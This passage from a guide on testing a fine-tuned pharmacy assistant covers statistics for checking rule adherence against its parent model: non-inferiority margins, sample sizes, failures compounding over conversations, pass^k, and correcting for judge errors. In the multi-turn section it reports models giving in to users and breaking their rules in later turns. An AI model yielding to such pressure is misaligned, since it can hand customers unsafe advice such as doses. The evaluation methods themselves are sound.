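The left side is the one-sided 95% upper limit on the loss. Doctors use the same approach to check that a convenient treatment isn't meaningfully worse than the standard one. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which each stroke patient has both a bedside and a video ward round on the same day, so every patient provides a pair of results.

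Suppose the pharmacy sets a margin of 5 points and runs 400 cases. The parent alone passes 34 of them, and the specialised model alone passes 30. The loss is 1 point, with a standard error of 2.0 and an upper limit of 4.3. The upper limit is below the margin, so the model passes. In the earlier example with 200 cases, the upper limit is 12.6, so the model fails.

An equivalence test also rules out an improvement larger than the margin. This matters when a change in either direction would cause trouble. If the assistant refers too few customers to the pharmacist, some may come to harm, and if it refers too many, the pharmacist can't keep up. The model passes if the whole 90% interval, the loss ± 1.645 standard errors, lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

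The number of cases depends on the margin m and on d, the share of cases where the models disagree:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

The first number sets the 5% risk of accepting a model that is worse by exactly the margin. The second gives an 80% chance of accepting one with no true loss. With d at 16%, the requirements are:

| Margin | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 99 | 138 |
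| 5 points | 396 | 549 |
| 3 points | 1,100 | 1,523 |
| 2 points | 2,474 | 3,426 |

Singh also uses the formula above for equivalence, but it gives too few cases because an equivalence test can fail on either side. The equivalence column therefore replaces 0.842 with 1.282. With only 396 cases, an equivalent model would pass at the 5-point margin about 60% of the time.

These figures assume no true loss. If the specialised model is 2 points worse, the pharmacy needs about 1,100 cases to show that the loss is under 5 points. It needs fewer cases if the specialised model and the original disagree less often. Even so, Singh estimates that it typically takes 800 items to show that a quantised model is within 2 points of its original on IFEval, which has only 541 prompts.

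The margin should reflect what the deployer can tolerate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used 2 points, which it judged to be the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. It also shows that a loss can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin, so significance alone isn't sufficient reason to reject a model. Elcock and colleagues' 5 points is another possible starting point, but a pharmacy might accept a larger loss in tone than in scope. The pharmacy has to set its margins before seeing the results, because otherwise it could always pick ones that the model meets. *PRISM* (2026) chose a 7-point margin after the results had been inspected and therefore labelled the analysis exploratory.

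### How failures add up over a conversation

If an assistant's replies were independent and it followed its rules in 98% of them, it would get through a 20-turn conversation without a failure only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To reach 95%, it would have to follow the rules in 99.7% of replies.

Replies in one conversation are rarely independent. Some customers push for a dose from start to finish and others never mention one, so failures cluster in a few conversations. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when trials share a hidden condition like this but are otherwise independent, the chance that all of them succeed is at least as high as a calculation assuming independence gives. In the extreme case, the assistant fails at every turn in 2% of conversations and never in the rest, so its average success rate per reply and its share of conversations without a failure are both 98%.

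Failures can also become more likely as a conversation goes on. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced more than 70% of models' multi-turn errors to their own earlier replies. *FIGS* (2026), which tests whether models give in to users over five turns, found 6% of such failures in the first reply and 57% to 63% in the last two. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has a 99.5% chance of following its rules in each of its first five replies and a 97.5% chance in each of the next 15. Someone who tested only the first five turns would expect 90% of 20-turn conversations to have no failures, but the true figure would be 67%.

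When average adherence is 98% per reply, the share of conversations with no failures can be anywhere from 60% to 98%, so the pharmacy should run full-length conversations and measure that share directly. Each conversation then provides one result, and the methods above apply.

If the team also wants to report a rate per reply, it should group the replies by conversation when it calculates the standard error:

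standard error = (1/n) × √[ Σ over conversations (Σ over replies (score − average score))² ]

Here n is the number of replies. Adding up each conversation's deviations before squaring them makes a run of related failures count as one large deviation. Miller found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. If a pharmacy has 60 conversations of 20 replies each, and replies in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,200 replies give about as much information as 250 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the grouped formula tends to give ranges that are too narrow when there are only a few dozen conversations.

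If the model is being compared with its parent, the score in this formula is the difference between the two models' scores. Different wordings of one test case also belong in the same group.

### Running each case more than once

A model may pass a case on one run and fail it on the next, because the software picks tokens partly at random. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

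pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If the assistant passes six of eight runs of one case, pass^4 is C(6, 4)/C(8, 4) = 15/70, or 21%. The team then averages this over all cases. Pass@k instead measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but not a pharmacy whose customers each see one reply.

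In *τ-bench*, models acted as customer service agents that had to follow a company's policy. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have completed some tasks much more reliably than others.

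Running each case several times reduces the noise in its score, but doesn't show how the model handles new cases. In an example of Miller's where the chance of passing a case ranges evenly from 0 to 100%, running each case four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score. Using the same number of runs to test four times as many cases would cut it to a quarter. A pharmacy should therefore write more cases first, and use repeats to find rules that the assistant follows only some of the time. Lowering the temperature to steady the results would test a different system from the one customers will use.

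### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

A judge's mistakes affect both kinds of test. If the judge detects only a share s of real failures, the bound after n apparently clean conversations becomes 3/(n × s). For example, a judge that misses half of all doses raises the 1% bound to 2%.

For other rules, the team can correct the measured pass rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

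true pass rate = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the share of real passes that the judge marks as passes, and q₀ is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. With the error rates of the *Instruct-FD* judge, the formula corrects a measured pass rate of 72% to about 90%.

A correction based on one model's replies can make a comparison between models worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a Gemma model was 4.8 points more accurate than a Qwen model on biology questions. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Of three methods that used separate human labels for each model, one gave a range too wide to be useful, and the other two correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated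 its lead at about 14 or 15 points. Separate labels are therefore necessary but don't make up for a poor judge, so a person should make the final decision on any rule where the judge performs badly.

### Setting acceptance rules

Matching the parent isn't enough if the parent was poor. In the invented results for Robin, the parent kept to its scope in only 56% of replies, so a specialised model could pass a non-inferiority test and still be unfit for customers. Each rule therefore needs a minimum pass rate as well as a margin. The pharmacy might write down rules like these before the pilot:

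| Clause | Separate cases | Accept only if |
|---|---|---|
| No doses | 300 | No reply gives a dose |
| Escalation | 300 | Every reply to an emergency opens with the phone number |
| Identity | 400 | Loss is under 5 points and adherence is over 90% |
| Scope | 400 | Loss is under 5 points and adherence is over 80% |
| 80 words | 400 | Loss is under 5 points and adherence is over 85% |
| Plain English | 100 | Loss is under 10 points and adherence is over 80% |

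"Under" refers to the upper 95% limit on the loss, and "over" to the lower 95% limit on adherence.

Testing six rules doesn't raise the risk of accepting a bad model, because the model has to pass all of them. A model that truly falls short on scope by the full margin still has at most a 5% chance of passing the scope test. However, testing more rules does raise the risk of rejecting a good model. A model with no true loss has an 80% chance of passing each of the last four comparisons, but only about a 41% chance of passing all four if the results are independent. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 680 cases for each comparison with a 5-point margin.

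Testing several candidates makes it more likely that an unacceptable one will pass by luck. If the pharmacy tries ten merge ratios that are all unacceptable, the chance that at least one passes could reach 40%. The simplest protection is to choose the best ratio on one set of cases and apply the acceptance rules to it on a fresh set. *PRISM* instead divided its 5% risk among five claims, allowing 1% for each.

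Many results will be inconclusive. Among 1,707 comparisons of quantised models with their originals, Singh found that 69% of the older ones and 78% of the newer ones showed neither a detectable difference nor equivalence within 2 points. The pharmacy should decide beforehand how many cases it will add if the result is inconclusive. If it adds a few at a time and stops as soon as the model passes, the model is much more likely to pass by luck.

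### Changes that require a new test

An accepted model is a particular combination of weights, software and prompt. The pharmacy should repeat the pilot after any of these changes:

- New weights, including further fine-tuning, a different adapter or a different adapter strength.
- A new merge ratio or merging method.
- A new chat template or tokeniser, or a change in how the website assembles messages.
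- A different level of quantisation, or new serving software.
- Any edit to the system prompt.

Kübler and colleagues show why quantisation and software belong on the list. Storing Llama-3.1-8B's weights in 4 bits lowered its average score on six benchmarks, including IFEval, by 1.7 points, while one 8-bit version showed no loss. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 57.2% to 17.7%, apparently because of a bug in the serving software. The same weights did much better in another program.

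If the judge or scoring program changes, the saved replies from both models need to be rescored. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's output, that model's mathematics score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Each new version should be compared with the original parent, not just with the version before it. Four successive updates could each lose 4 points, which is within a 5-point margin, and together leave the assistant 16 points worse than the model the pharmacy started with.
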